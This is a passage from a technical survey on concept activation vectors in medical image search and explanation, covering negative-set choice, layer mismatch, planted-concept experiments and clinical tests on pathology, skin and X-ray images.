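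Suppose a vector trained on 20 labels, half of them positive, has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction, and the error is at right angles to that direction. Halving the variance raises the cosine to about 0.95, which is still an angle of 19 degrees. Getting closer requires labeling more fused glands. Wenkmann and Garreau also found, though only by experiment, that using more concept images generally made the vector more stable.

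Stability is not the same as accuracy, and Wenkmann and Garreau caution that a larger concept set can still represent the concept poorly. In the stain example, imagine that a fifth of the patches labelled "fused" are really very dark patches without fused glands. The average of the concept images becomes

$$0.8\,(1,0)+0.2\,(1.6,2)=(1.12,0.4),$$

and the pattern vector tilts about 20 degrees towards dark staining. Adding negatives makes the result more repeatable, but what it repeats is the wrong direction.

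### The choice of negative images defines "less"

As the number of negatives grows, the pattern vector approaches $\mu_+-\mu_-$, and $\mu_-$ depends entirely on which images the developers count as "without the concept". Researchers have used random photographs, images of other concepts and pure noise. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues call this choice "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. To show how much could go wrong, they designed an attack that manipulates the concept vector to push the sensitivities of chosen classes above or below zero. The attack is a deliberate worst case, so it doesn't measure how much harm an ordinary careless choice would do.

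Moving a slider down subtracts $\mu_+-\mu_-$ from the query, which moves the query away from the average concept image and towards the average negative image. "Less fused" therefore means "more like the negative set", so its meaning depends on which images that set contains.

This fits the glandless tissue that SMILY's fused-glands slider sometimes returned, and the formula shows how much the mix of negatives matters. Suppose a share $p$ of the negative images show separate glands and the rest show no glands. Writing $F$, $S$ and $N_0$ for the average embeddings of fused glands, separate glands and glandless tissue, the pattern vector is

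$$F-\big(pS+(1-p)N_0\big)=(F-S)+(1-p)(S-N_0).$$

The first part, $F-S$, is the relative vector. The second part adds or removes glands altogether. Its weight is the share of glandless images in the negative set, so it matters much less when 10% of the negatives are glandless than when 50% are.

Developers can compromise between the ordinary vector and the relative one by including a few glandless images in the negative set. Alternatively, the interface could use different vectors for upward and downward moves, since the search doesn't require them to be the same.

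Two sliders that share a negative set can also have similar effects. In the toy version with coordinates for the presence of glands and for fusion, suppose glandless tissue, at $(0,0)$, is the negative set for both sliders. The vector for fused glands is then $(1,1)$ and the vector for separate glands is $(1,0)$. These are only 45 degrees apart, although a pathologist would regard the two patterns as alternatives. The separate-glands vector also gives both patterns the same concept score of 1, so moving that slider up favours them equally.

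*ConEx* (2026), a method for marking the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, uses images of the other concepts on its list as negative examples. If a pathology slider were built this way, the meaning of "less fused" would depend on the other concepts on the list, and adding a new concept would change every existing slider. For example, if the other concepts were stroma and overstaining, turning down fusion would bring up slides that are darker and have more stroma.

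No negative set is right for every purpose. If the set is a random sample of the gallery, "less fused" means "more like typical tissue", which is at least easy to explain to a user. Developers should choose the set deliberately and check the downward direction separately.

### Why a vector from one layer may not describe another

A network processes an image in layers, and developers can compute a concept vector in any of them. A search slider works in the final embedding, whereas a TCAV explanation often uses an inner layer. *Explaining Explainability* proves that a vector in an inner layer can have an exact counterpart in the embedding only under very restrictive conditions. Evidence about an inner-layer vector for fused glands therefore may not apply to the slider's vector for the same concept.

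Let $f$ be the function that turns the activations $z$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. A step $u$ in the earlier layer has the same effect as a step $v$ in the later layer if, for every possible $z$,

$$f(z+u)=f(z)+v .$$

The published proof differentiates both sides of this equation, but there is a shorter route. Choose any matrix $M$ for which $Mu=v$, and define $g(z)=f(z)-Mz$. Then

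$$g(z+u)=f(z)+v-Mz-v=g(z),$$

so $g$ repeats itself with every step $u$. Therefore

$$f(z)=Mz+g(z),$$

a linear function plus one that is periodic along the concept vector. Any function of this form also satisfies the original equation, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient. A network could in principle compute such a function, but it would be a strange coincidence if its period matched the vector for fused glands.

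Sliders make the condition even stricter because users choose many settings. If the two steps must match at every setting, $g$ has to repeat after steps of every size, so it must be constant along $u$. The map between the layers must then be exactly linear in that direction.

Ordinary networks break this condition at almost every layer. A common building block, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to its input raises the output by 1 if the input was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and by 0 if it was −3, so no single step in the output matches all three cases. For the sigmoid function, another common building block, *Explaining Explainability* shows that no step in the input matches a single step in the output across all cases.

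TCAV uses infinitesimal steps, which avoid the problem only for a single image. A smooth function is nearly linear over a tiny distance, so a tiny step along $u$ has the same effect as one along $J(z)u$ in the later layer, where $J(z)$ is the matrix of $f$'s derivatives at $z$. But $J(z)$ differs from image to image, so the matching direction does too, and TCAV uses one vector for the whole class.

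A linear layer, like the one that ends the network design SMILY borrowed, is a useful exception because every vector has an exact counterpart across it. Pattern vectors computed before and after the layer match automatically. If the layer multiplies activations by $M$, it also multiplies both group means by $M$, so the difference of means changes from $u$ to $Mu$, as required. Unregularised separating vectors generally don't match, even though a match is possible, for the same reason that they react badly to scaling. If the layer doubles one coordinate, the classifier halves its weight there.

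*Explaining Explainability* recommends computing vectors in several layers, and reports experiments in which different layers gave contradictory TCAV scores for the same concept. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, instead train a system to merge the vectors from different layers into one, and report more consistent results. The merged vector may give scores that agree better, but the proof shows that it can't have an identical effect in every layer of an ordinary network.

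The same argument applies to two different networks, with $f$ as the map from one embedding space to the other. A hospital that replaces its search engine's network with a newer foundation model can't expect its old concept vectors to work with the new model. It can reuse the labelled images to compute new ones, but it would have to test each slider again.

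## Experiments in which the true concept is known

Proofs and toy examples show what can go wrong with a concept vector. Measuring how often it goes wrong requires a known correct answer, which ordinary images don't have. If a classifier gets a high TCAV score for fused glands, nobody can look up whether it really uses fusion. Nobody knows, either, where a patch's embedding would move if its glands fused and nothing else changed.

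Researchers plant concepts in images by drawing artificial pictures or adding a mark to real ones, so they know which images contain the concept and what the network needs it for. None of the experiments in this section included an image search, so their implications for a search slider are predictions.

### Networks trained on coloured shapes

*Explaining Explainability* introduces Elements, a set of artificial pictures that each contain four shapes of varying colour, texture, size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours, four kinds of shape and three textures. A small network learns to recognise 69 classes, one for every combination of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A picture can belong to several classes.

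Because each picture contains four shapes, a network can't reliably identify a striped triangle by finding stripes in one place and a triangle in another, so an accurate network has to use the concepts properly. The correct TCAV results are therefore known in advance. For the class "striped triangles", stripes and triangles should get high scores, and every other concept should get a low score or one no different from a random vector's.

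### When two concepts occur together

The researchers trained a network on each of three versions of the pictures:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally common.
- In the second, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- In the third, all triangles are red and nothing else is.

They then computed 30 vectors for each concept, each with a different random set of negative examples, and compared their directions. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

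This changed the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers. In the second, red also scored high, although colour is not part of the class definition.

*Explaining Explainability* argues that the high score for red is misleading. Of the 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network misclassified none of these, so it probably wasn't relying on red. A network that required red would have missed the green and blue triangles, but this result doesn't rule out one that uses red as extra evidence. In the second version every red shape is a triangle, so a network could use colour as a clue without making mistakes. A better test would be whether the network classifies striped red squares, which were absent from its training data, as striped triangles.

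The evidence that the vectors are entangled doesn't depend on that argument. The paper defines entanglement by concept scores. The red vector, for example, is entangled with "triangle" if pictures of triangles score higher on it than pictures without them. Triangle pictures scored about the same on the red vector as random pictures in the first version, and higher in the other two.

The concept score also determines how large a bonus a slider gives each gallery image, so we would expect a "red" slider built on the second or third network to bring up triangles too.

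#### The network or the probe set?

The experiment does not show whether the entanglement comes from the network or from the probe pictures. For the red probe set, the researchers used pictures in which all four shapes were red, limited to the combinations allowed in each version. In the second version, every such picture showed four red triangles. The classifier that produces the vector had to separate these from pictures of mixed shapes, and it could use shape as easily as colour. The vector could therefore be entangled even if the network kept shape and colour perfectly separate.

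To repair a slider, a developer needs to know which of the two is at fault. If it is the probe set, better images will help. In the second version, for example, comparing red triangles with green and blue ones would remove shape from the comparison. This is impossible in the third version because every triangle is red. The equivalent for a fusion slider would be to compare fused and separate glands with the same staining, which is possible only if the archive contains both.

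Before Elements, Ramaswamy and colleagues had shown in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2023) that different probe sets can give different explanations of the same model for the same concept, as *Explaining Explainability* recounts. Two hospitals that each collect their own examples of fused glands could likewise end up with sliders that behave differently, even on the same search engine.

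#### Concepts that exclude each other

A shape in Elements can have only one colour, and the colour vectors tend to point away from one another, so the vector for red also means "not green" and "not blue". The effect was weaker in a version with six colours.

For pattern vectors there is a simple reason. Suppose there are $k$ equally common colours and the negative set mixes them all. Each colour's vector is then its own average minus the overall average, so the $k$ vectors add up to zero. If they also have the same length and are equally far apart, the cosine similarity between any two is

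$$-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

This gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. With only two alternatives it gives −1, so turning one slider up is the same as turning the other down. This would happen if a developer made one slider for fused glands and another for separate glands, using probe images that contained only those two patterns in equal numbers.

### When a vector covers only part of the picture

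The inner layers of many image networks are arranged as a grid. Each position holds a list of numbers describing one part of the picture, so a concept vector computed there also has a part $v_{ij}$ for each position. An image with activations $g_{ij}$ gets the concept score

$$V\cdot g=\sum_{i,j}v_{ij}\cdot g_{ij}.$$

If $v_{ij}$ is close to zero somewhere, it makes no difference whether the concept appears there.

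*Explaining Explainability* tests concept vectors with probe sets that show a concept in only one place. When red shapes appeared only on the left, the vector was close to zero over much of the right. The same happened with photographs of stripes when the researchers greyed out either the middle or the edges. They also trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for the right often scored no better than random vectors.

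A slider could work in one part of the frame and fail in another. If every probe image had its fused glands in the centre, a gallery patch with fusion near the edge might get little or no bonus. SMILY is partly protected because it stores each patch in eight orientations and uses the best match. A vector that responds more strongly to glands on the left can still detect one on the right in the mirror image. But rotating or mirroring a patch leaves its centre in place, so this doesn't help with a vector that responds more strongly to glands in the middle.

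An evenly spread probe set may not be enough either. On photographs of stripes, each vector had its own uneven pattern, which changed with the random negatives and disappeared only when the researchers averaged the maps from many vectors. A slider normally uses a single vector, so it keeps the pattern its negative set produced. The obvious remedy is to average several vectors, which for pattern vectors with equally large negative sets is the same as computing one vector from all the negatives together.

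It is unclear how far this applies to a finished embedding. SMILY's 128 numbers don't form a grid, and many networks average over positions before producing an embedding, which removes much of the information about location. The researchers also ran a preliminary test on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that many pathology foundation models use. The transformer's TCAV scores still depended on location, but much less than those of an older convolutional network.

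### How often layers disagree

The proof shows that vectors in different layers can't normally have identical effects, but not how large the mismatch is. *Explaining Explainability* measures the mismatch by taking a small step along a concept vector in one layer and comparing the result with a step in a later layer. Some mismatch remained even with the best step the researchers could find in the later layer. The ordinary concept vector did worse than this best step but better than vectors learned from random images, so a concept's vectors in two layers are related but not equivalent.

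The disagreement between layers can reverse the conclusion about a concept's influence. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer of the Elements network and a negative one in the next. Linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so poor detection doesn't explain the contradiction.

To find out how common this is, the researchers gave each pair of a class and a concept a consistency score. If $L^+$ of the $L$ layers have a TCAV score above that of random vectors, the consistency is

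$$2\left|\frac{L^+}{L}-\frac12\right|.$$

It is 1 if the influence has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5.

| | Elements | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a class and a concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs scoring 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs scoring 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The test on photographs used eight layers, for which coin flips would give an average of about 0.27. Layers therefore agree far more often than they would by chance, but someone who checks only one layer still runs a real risk of getting an answer that other layers contradict.

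Sliders don't use TCAV scores, so these percentages are not their failure rates. The images that the researchers generated to match a concept vector as strongly as possible are more relevant. For "car", vectors from earlier layers produced box-like shapes, and recognisable parts of cars appeared only in later layers. A search that used an early layer as its embedding would probably return boxy objects when a user asked for "more car".

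### Planted marks in skin images and X-rays

Elements shows whether a network needs a concept, but not the correct direction for that concept in the network's activation space. Pahde and colleagues measured the true direction for each image by making two copies, one with the concept and one without, and taking the difference between their activations.

They used three sets of images:

- **Skin lesions.** They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images, so that the network could learn to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma.
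- **Hand X-rays.** The network had to assign each hand to one of five age groups, and the researchers brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- **Synthetic birds.** Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so the network had to use the defining part.

The researchers then compared concept vectors with the true directions by average cosine similarity over the images. In VGG16, one of three networks they tested, pattern vectors aligned better with the true directions than the separating vectors of a support vector machine did, in every convolutional layer and for all three sets of images. The separating vectors were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations beforehand improved the separating vectors' alignment on the skin images and X-rays, but the pattern vectors still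 aligned better.

#### What alignment means for a search

The true direction in this experiment is what a user wants from a moderate slider setting: the same image, with the concept added. Suppose adding the concept moves an image's embedding from $q$ to $q+d$, and the slider's vector $V$ has length 1 and makes an angle $\theta$ with $d$. The squared distance from the moved query to the altered copy is

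$$\lVert q+d-(q+aV)\rVert^2=\lVert d\rVert^2-2a\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta+a^2.$$

This distance is smallest at $a=\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta$, where it equals $\lVert d\rVert\sin\theta$. With a cosine of 0.9, the best setting leaves 44% of the original distance, and with a cosine of 0.5 it leaves 87%. The better-aligned vector should therefore get closer to the altered copy.

This would be easy to test on retrieval. A researcher could put the marked and unmarked copies of each skin image in a gallery, search with the unmarked copy, turn up the timestamp slider, and record how often the marked copy ranks first.

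However, planted concepts give pattern vectors an advantage that they may not have in practice. Let $\mu_0$ be what the average embedding of the concept images would be if the concept were removed from them. The pattern vector is then

$$\mu_+-\mu_-=(\mu_+-\mu_0)+(\mu_0-\mu_-).$$

The first part is the average true change, and the second is every other difference between the two groups. When researchers add a mark to randomly chosen images, the groups are otherwise alike, so the second part is close to zero, as in a randomised trial. Fused glands aren't assigned at random. Patches that have them may also come from older patients or a different laboratory, and the pattern vector includes those differences. The experiment therefore supports pattern vectors most strongly for concepts that aren't correlated with anything else.

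#### Effects on TCAV scores

The birds can be used to check TCAV, because the network must depend on each class's defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, the value for no influence. Pattern vectors reached the maximum distance in all three networks, while separating vectors did so only in ResNet18.

This measure ignores the sign, so a vector that pointed the wrong way every time would also get a perfect score. The researchers' maps of sensitivity across the image give some reassurance, because with pattern vectors they showed positive sensitivity at the right part of the bird. But for one wing concept in VGG16, the separating vector picked up so much noise elsewhere in the picture that the overall sensitivity was negative.

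#### Removing the planted shortcut

Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to make the networks stop relying on timestamps and brightness. They trained each network further with a penalty that grows with its sensitivity to the concept vector. If the vector points in the wrong direction, the penalty suppresses sensitivity to something other than the intended concept.

The table shows accuracy when every test image contains the planted mark, so a network that relies on the mark is misled. The "separating" column gives the best result from four kinds of separating vector. The last column shows how correction with the pattern vector changed accuracy on clean images.

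| Network and planted mark | Uncorrected | Separating | Pattern | Clean images, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% | 82% → 80% |
| VGG16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% | 78% → 78% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% | 84% → 76% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% | 76% → 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% | 87% → 86% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% | 79% → 74% |

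Pattern vectors did better in five of the six cases, and by a wide margin for timestamps in VGG16. The exception was brightness in ResNet18, where the researchers think other useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction. In two cases the correction also lowered scores on clean images by five points or more, so the vector probably included information the network needed. If a search used an entangled vector like this, turning down a timestamp slider would also remove some of the lesion's distinguishing features.

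### Shortcut correction with very few examples

Pahde and colleagues had thousands of images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested similar corrections in conditions closer to those of a small medical archive. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and the shortcut coincided with the class 98% of the time. That left eight training images in each group that broke the pattern.

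Some shortcuts were artificial, such as the brightness behind a small square or the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling people. Others occurred naturally. In images of lymph-node tissue, for example, the colour cast depended on which of two hospitals had prepared the slide, and the researchers chose the images so that most of those showing cancer came from one hospital.

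Two of the corrections used concept vectors. One was the penalty that Pahde and colleagues had used. The other, projection, gives every image the same value along the concept vector, so differences in the concept no longer reach later layers. The most successful method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses no concept vector. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, has a teacher label them, and adds those the network misclassified to the training data.

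The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. A network that relies on the shortcut alone would score 50% in the "both classes" rows.

| Shortcut | Uncorrected | Projection | Penalty | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness, both classes | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Watermark, both classes | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Gender (for blond hair), both classes | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
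| Hospital colour, both classes | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Hospital colour, one class | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicle size (for maturity) | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Projection improved accuracy on all nine datasets in the study, including three not shown here. This is encouraging for the "ignore" control that a slider can't provide, because a search engine could build one by projecting the query and the whole gallery in this way. An "ignore the hospital" control would need no expert labels, since an archive usually knows which hospital each slide came from. That these controls would work in search is still a prediction, partly because Delzer and Bender also retrained the later layers after projecting, and a search engine that only compares embeddings has no such step.

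The gains were small for gender, which is a more complicated visual concept than brightness or a watermark. Delzer and Bender warn that a vector learned from eight unusual images may be misaligned with the shortcut or entangled with features the network needs. A fusion slider has the same weakness if only a few of the fused glands in its probe set are free of dark staining.

They also compute each vector from images of a single class, so the diagnosis doesn't become part of the shortcut's direction. A developer could do the same for an overstaining slider by comparing overstained and well-stained slides of the same Gleason grade. This is harder for fused glands, because fusion helps define the grade.

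The study mostly confirms the advantage of pattern vectors, which usually beat separating vectors when used for projection. But choosing the better vector was difficult. Most of the validation sets had only two images in each rare group, so a poor setting could look good by luck. Even on the follicle images, where the rare groups were larger, the vector chosen through validation was a separating vector that scored 76.6% on the test images, while a pattern vector with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%.

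The best layer was just as hard to predict. For background brightness, projection worked best right after the first convolutional layer. For gender, the best layer differed between two versions of the same dataset, and projecting after the first layer helped in one version but hurt in the other. Slider developers who can choose which layer supplies the embedding will probably need held-out images to make that choice.

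Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with noisy labels from a semi-automatic method that groups images by which parts influenced the network. For follicle size, 63% to 97% of these labels were right, depending on the group. With these labels, the penalty method scored 68.8%, worse than no correction, while projection scored 78.3%, slightly better than with the true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute such unexpected improvements largely to unreliable model selection.

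## Tests of concept vectors on real clinical images

Tests on real clinical images show whether concept vectors can capture the features clinicians look for, although these images have no planted answers. In a test on skin cancer, *Explaining Explainability* found that vectors captured rulers and dark image corners much better than the features dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma.

The researchers trained a network to recognise melanoma in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other lesion 91% of the time. The concept images came from a second collection, derm7pt, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks. The researchers themselves labelled three more features that have nothing to do with the disease but that a network could use as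 shortcuts: rulers, dark borders and dark corners. They trained each vector on 70 images of its concept.

The vectors for clinical concepts classified only 50–65% of test images correctly when the negative set was random images, and chance would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used images that experts had labelled "absent" for the feature. The vectors for rulers, borders and corners reached 80–90%.

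### Opposite features with similar vectors

Using the "absent" images as negatives raised accuracy, but opposed concepts often had the most similar vectors. Dermatologists distinguish regular from irregular vascular structures (visible patterns of blood vessels), so the two vectors should point in different directions. But the vector for regular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures, and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared when the negative sets were random.

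The researchers suspect that the shared negative set is the cause. Both vectors include the step from "no visible vessels" to "visible vessels", just as the vectors for fused and separate glands share a step when both use glandless tissue as the negative set.

*Explaining Explainability* concludes that the vectors don't represent their labelled concepts, and that neither negative set gives meaningful TCAV scores. The similarity of 0.11 is weak evidence by itself, because a vector for irregular vessels should partly represent vessels in general. The low accuracies are stronger evidence. A relative vector, trained to separate irregular from regular vessels directly, would remove what the two have in common, but the researchers didn't try one.

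The TCAV scores did not reveal any problem. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma in most layers, as a dermatologist would expect, and the choice of negative set made little difference. But the scores could be high even if the network does not reason like a dermatologist. The images with irregular features may include more melanomas than the negative set does. The vector would then point partly towards "melanoma" in general, and a step in that direction would raise the network's melanoma output.

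High accuracy didn't guarantee a clear answer either. In one layer, the ruler vectors suggested that rulers made a melanoma diagnosis more likely, but in a later layer they suggested that rulers made it less likely, although the vectors' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

### Why subtle features are harder to capture

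The researchers think this is because rulers and dark corners are simpler. A ruler looks much the same in every picture, but an irregular streak may cover a small part of the lesion and can only be called irregular by comparison with the streaks around it. The network was also trained first on everyday photographs and then only to separate melanoma from other lesions, so it didn't have to represent streaks separately from the other features that make a lesion look malignant.

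The size of the change matters especially when images are scarce. Suppose the concept scores of images with and without the feature follow normal distributions with equal spread, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. For groups of equal size, the accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation, and 90% to about 2.6 standard deviations. With 70 images, chance differences between the groups can easily obscure the smaller gap.

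A search can work with a poorer vector than an explanation can, because the user sees only the highest-ranked images. The table shows how many of the top 1% of images would show the concept under the same assumptions, if 10% of the gallery showed it and the slider were pushed so far that only the concept score counted.

| Accuracy of the vector | Gap between groups, in standard deviations | Top 1% of results that show the concept |
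|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 28% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 76% |
| 80% | 1.7 | 89% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 99% |

So even if a vector mislabels a quarter of all images, most of the results on a page could still be correct. This estimate was calculated rather than tested on skin images, and it ignores the requirement that results resemble the query. But it may help explain how SMILY's sliders could do well in blinded ratings while similar vectors did badly on skin lesions.

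### Retinopathy, breast tissue and chest X-rays

The 2018 paper that introduced concept vectors also reported their first medical test, on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The grades run from level 0 (no disease) to level 4. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for relevant features and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also high for a type of aneurysm that belongs to a higher level. This suggested a plausible cause for the network's frequent mistake of grading level 1 as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that feature less weight at level 1, but nobody tested whether this would correct the mistakes.

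Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the idea with six kinds of retinal damage and 45 images in each positive and negative set. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, ranked as the most important concept for level 1, which matches the diagnostic criteria. For level 2, however, the top concept was a vessel abnormality mainly associated with level 3.

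They also compared TCAV with a concept bottleneck model, which identified 86% of the concepts correctly. Training such a model requires images labelled with the grade and all six concepts, which only one of the seven datasets had. On a test set drawn from several sources, the bottleneck model graded 25% of images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary network. TCAV needs no retraining and can use concept images from elsewhere, a considerable advantage when labels are scarce.

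In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (2021), Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues built networks to predict three biomarkers that guide breast cancer treatment: the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2. Laboratories normally need special stains to measure these, but the networks used routinely stained tissue. For small patches, the AUCs were 0.94, 0.94 and 0.81 respectively. The researchers then computed TCAV scores for six concepts chosen with breast pathologists, using at least 100 patches per concept.

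Predictions of positive oestrogen receptor status were associated with low-grade cancer, and predictions of negative status with immune cells in the tumour. Both associations were already known, which is reassuring, but a network could produce this agreement without using tumour grade if it relied on something that usually accompanies low grade.

In a second analysis, Gamble and colleagues grouped patches by visual similarity and had pathologists describe the groups without seeing the predictions. The networks mostly classified mucin-producing tumours as receptor-negative, although most such tumours are positive. TCAV could not have revealed this error because mucin wasn't among the six concepts.

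Automatic concept discovery tries to avoid this dependence on a list. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (2022), Sauter, Lodde and colleagues cut skin-tissue images into segments, grouped similar segments and computed a TCAV score for each group. The method exposed several biases they had deliberately introduced, including differences in staining. But the groups were sometimes harder to interpret than those from everyday photographs, so a person still had to work out what each one showed.

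#### Large and small findings on chest X-rays

The chest X-ray work is closer to steering. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into an embedding and then redraws the image from it. They added a concept vector to an X-ray's embedding and looked at which parts of the redrawn image changed. Adding a vector for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) made the heart larger in the redrawn image.

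To measure this, they compared the changed region with a box drawn around the finding. The overlap is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't meet. The table compares averaged concept vectors from the NIH dataset with Latent Shift, an older method that changes the embedding by following a classifier's gradient.

| Finding | Concept vector | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.363 | 0.286 |
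| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

Only cardiomegaly worked well. Maksudov and colleagues suggest two reasons: the autoencoder redraws small details poorly, and small findings can appear anywhere in the lung, whereas the heart is always in roughly the same place. Poor redrawing wouldn't affect a search engine, which returns real images, but the varying location of findings could. If an embedding stores a nodule in the left lung differently from one in the right, a single vector has to average the two.

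### Features that come in degrees

A nucleus has a size, and any line between "large" and "not large" is arbitrary. Pathologists judge nuclear size when they grade breast cancer, and *Cutting out the middleman* (2016) notes that such grading is hard to reproduce because it is subjective. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the yes/no label with a measurement. If $c_j$ is the average nuclear area in image $j$ and $x_j$ is the image's activations, linear regression finds the weights $w$ that best fit

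$$c_j\approx w\cdot x_j+b .$$

The regression concept vector is $w$, the direction in which the predicted area rises fastest.

Such a vector could give a slider meaningful units. Moving a query by $\alpha$ along $w/\lVert w\rVert$ raises its predicted nuclear area by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, so an increase of $\Delta$ requires

$$\alpha=\frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A developer could then mark the slider in square micrometres instead of arbitrary steps. This would extend the method, which Graziani and colleagues used to explain a classifier, not to steer a search.

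A regression vector shares the weaknesses of a separating vector, because it too predicts the concept from the activations. The corresponding pattern vector predicts the activations from the measurement:

$$v=\frac{\sum_j(c_j-\bar c)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_j(c_j-\bar c)^2},$$

where the bars denote averages. If the measurement can only be 0 or 1, this reduces to the difference between the two group means.

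Graziani and colleagues tested their vectors on a network that detects breast cancer in lymph-node tissue. They used 300 patches in which the nuclei were already outlined, and measured the nuclei's size, shape and texture. To summarise a concept's influence, they multiplied the regression's $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) by the average sensitivity $\hat\mu$, divided by the standard deviation of the sensitivities $\hat\sigma$:

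$$Br=R^2\,\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

They then rescaled the scores so that the strongest was 1 or −1. Unlike TCAV, this score shrinks when the vector fits poorly. Contrast, a texture measure, pushed the network towards "tumour" ($Br=0.25$, TCAV score 0.75), and correlation, another texture measure, pushed it the other way ($Br=-1$, TCAV score 0.1). The regression for the Euler number, a measure of shape, was so unstable that its vectors may have been random. TCAV still gave this concept a p-value of 0.01, whereas the new score gave 1.0.

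### When experts disagree about the labels

Measurement removes some of the subjectivity, but there is no agreed way to measure "silky" tissue or irregular streaks. If experts disagree about a feature, a vector can't be more reliable than their labels. Gamble and colleagues suspect that such disagreement partly explains their weaker results for HER2, which observers assess less consistently than the other two biomarkers.

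Disagreement also makes a good vector look worse than it is. Suppose a vector is right about the true concept 80% of the time, and 15% of the test labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is then

$$0.80\times0.85+0.20\times0.15=0.71 .$$

Some of the gap between streaks and rulers in the melanoma case could therefore come from the labels.

The best reply to this objection is that random errors do little harm to the direction of a pattern vector. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels in each of two equal groups is wrong at random, the vector becomes

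$$\big((1-\epsilon)\mu_++\epsilon\mu_-\big)-\big(\epsilon\mu_++(1-\epsilon)\mu_-\big)=(1-2\epsilon)(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

Random labeling errors shorten the concept vector without changing its direction, and using more images can compensate for the extra noise. Systematic errors, such as mistaking dark staining for fusion, do change its direction, as in the earlier stain example.

Reliability also differs between concepts, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to any one. *ReCAP* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which concepts to use in a diagnosis, reports that prediction errors vary between concepts on real medical images, and that its selection can avoid the unreliable ones. The developer of a search tool could likewise test each vector on held-out images and leave out the sliders for those that fail.

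### Findings that occur together for biological reasons

Researchers can break the link between two concepts in synthetic images by drawing new combinations, but they can't choose which features occur together in real disease. Fused glands, for example, come with other tissue changes, and the pathologist who named concepts from SMILY's results saw two of them as biologically related to fusion.

Storås and Sundgaard dealt with this by balancing their probe sets, so that other retinal findings were equally common among the positive and negative images. To see why this helps, suppose a second finding shifts an embedding by $u$, and a share $p_+$ of the positive images and $p_-$ of the negative images have it. If the effects of the two findings simply add up, the pattern vector contains an unwanted part

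$$(p_+-p_-)\,u .$$

With shares of 90% and 30%, the vector includes 60% of the second finding's effect. With equal shares it includes none.

Balancing works only for labelled findings, and it requires images of unusual combinations, which run out quickly. The four retinal datasets with labelled lesions contained just 49 images of neovascularisation (the growth of abnormal new vessels), and the probe set for that concept needed 45.

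Perfect separation may not even be desirable for a search, because a pathologist who asks for more fusion probably wants realistic tissue, including the changes that normally accompany fusion.

### Using a vector from another hospital

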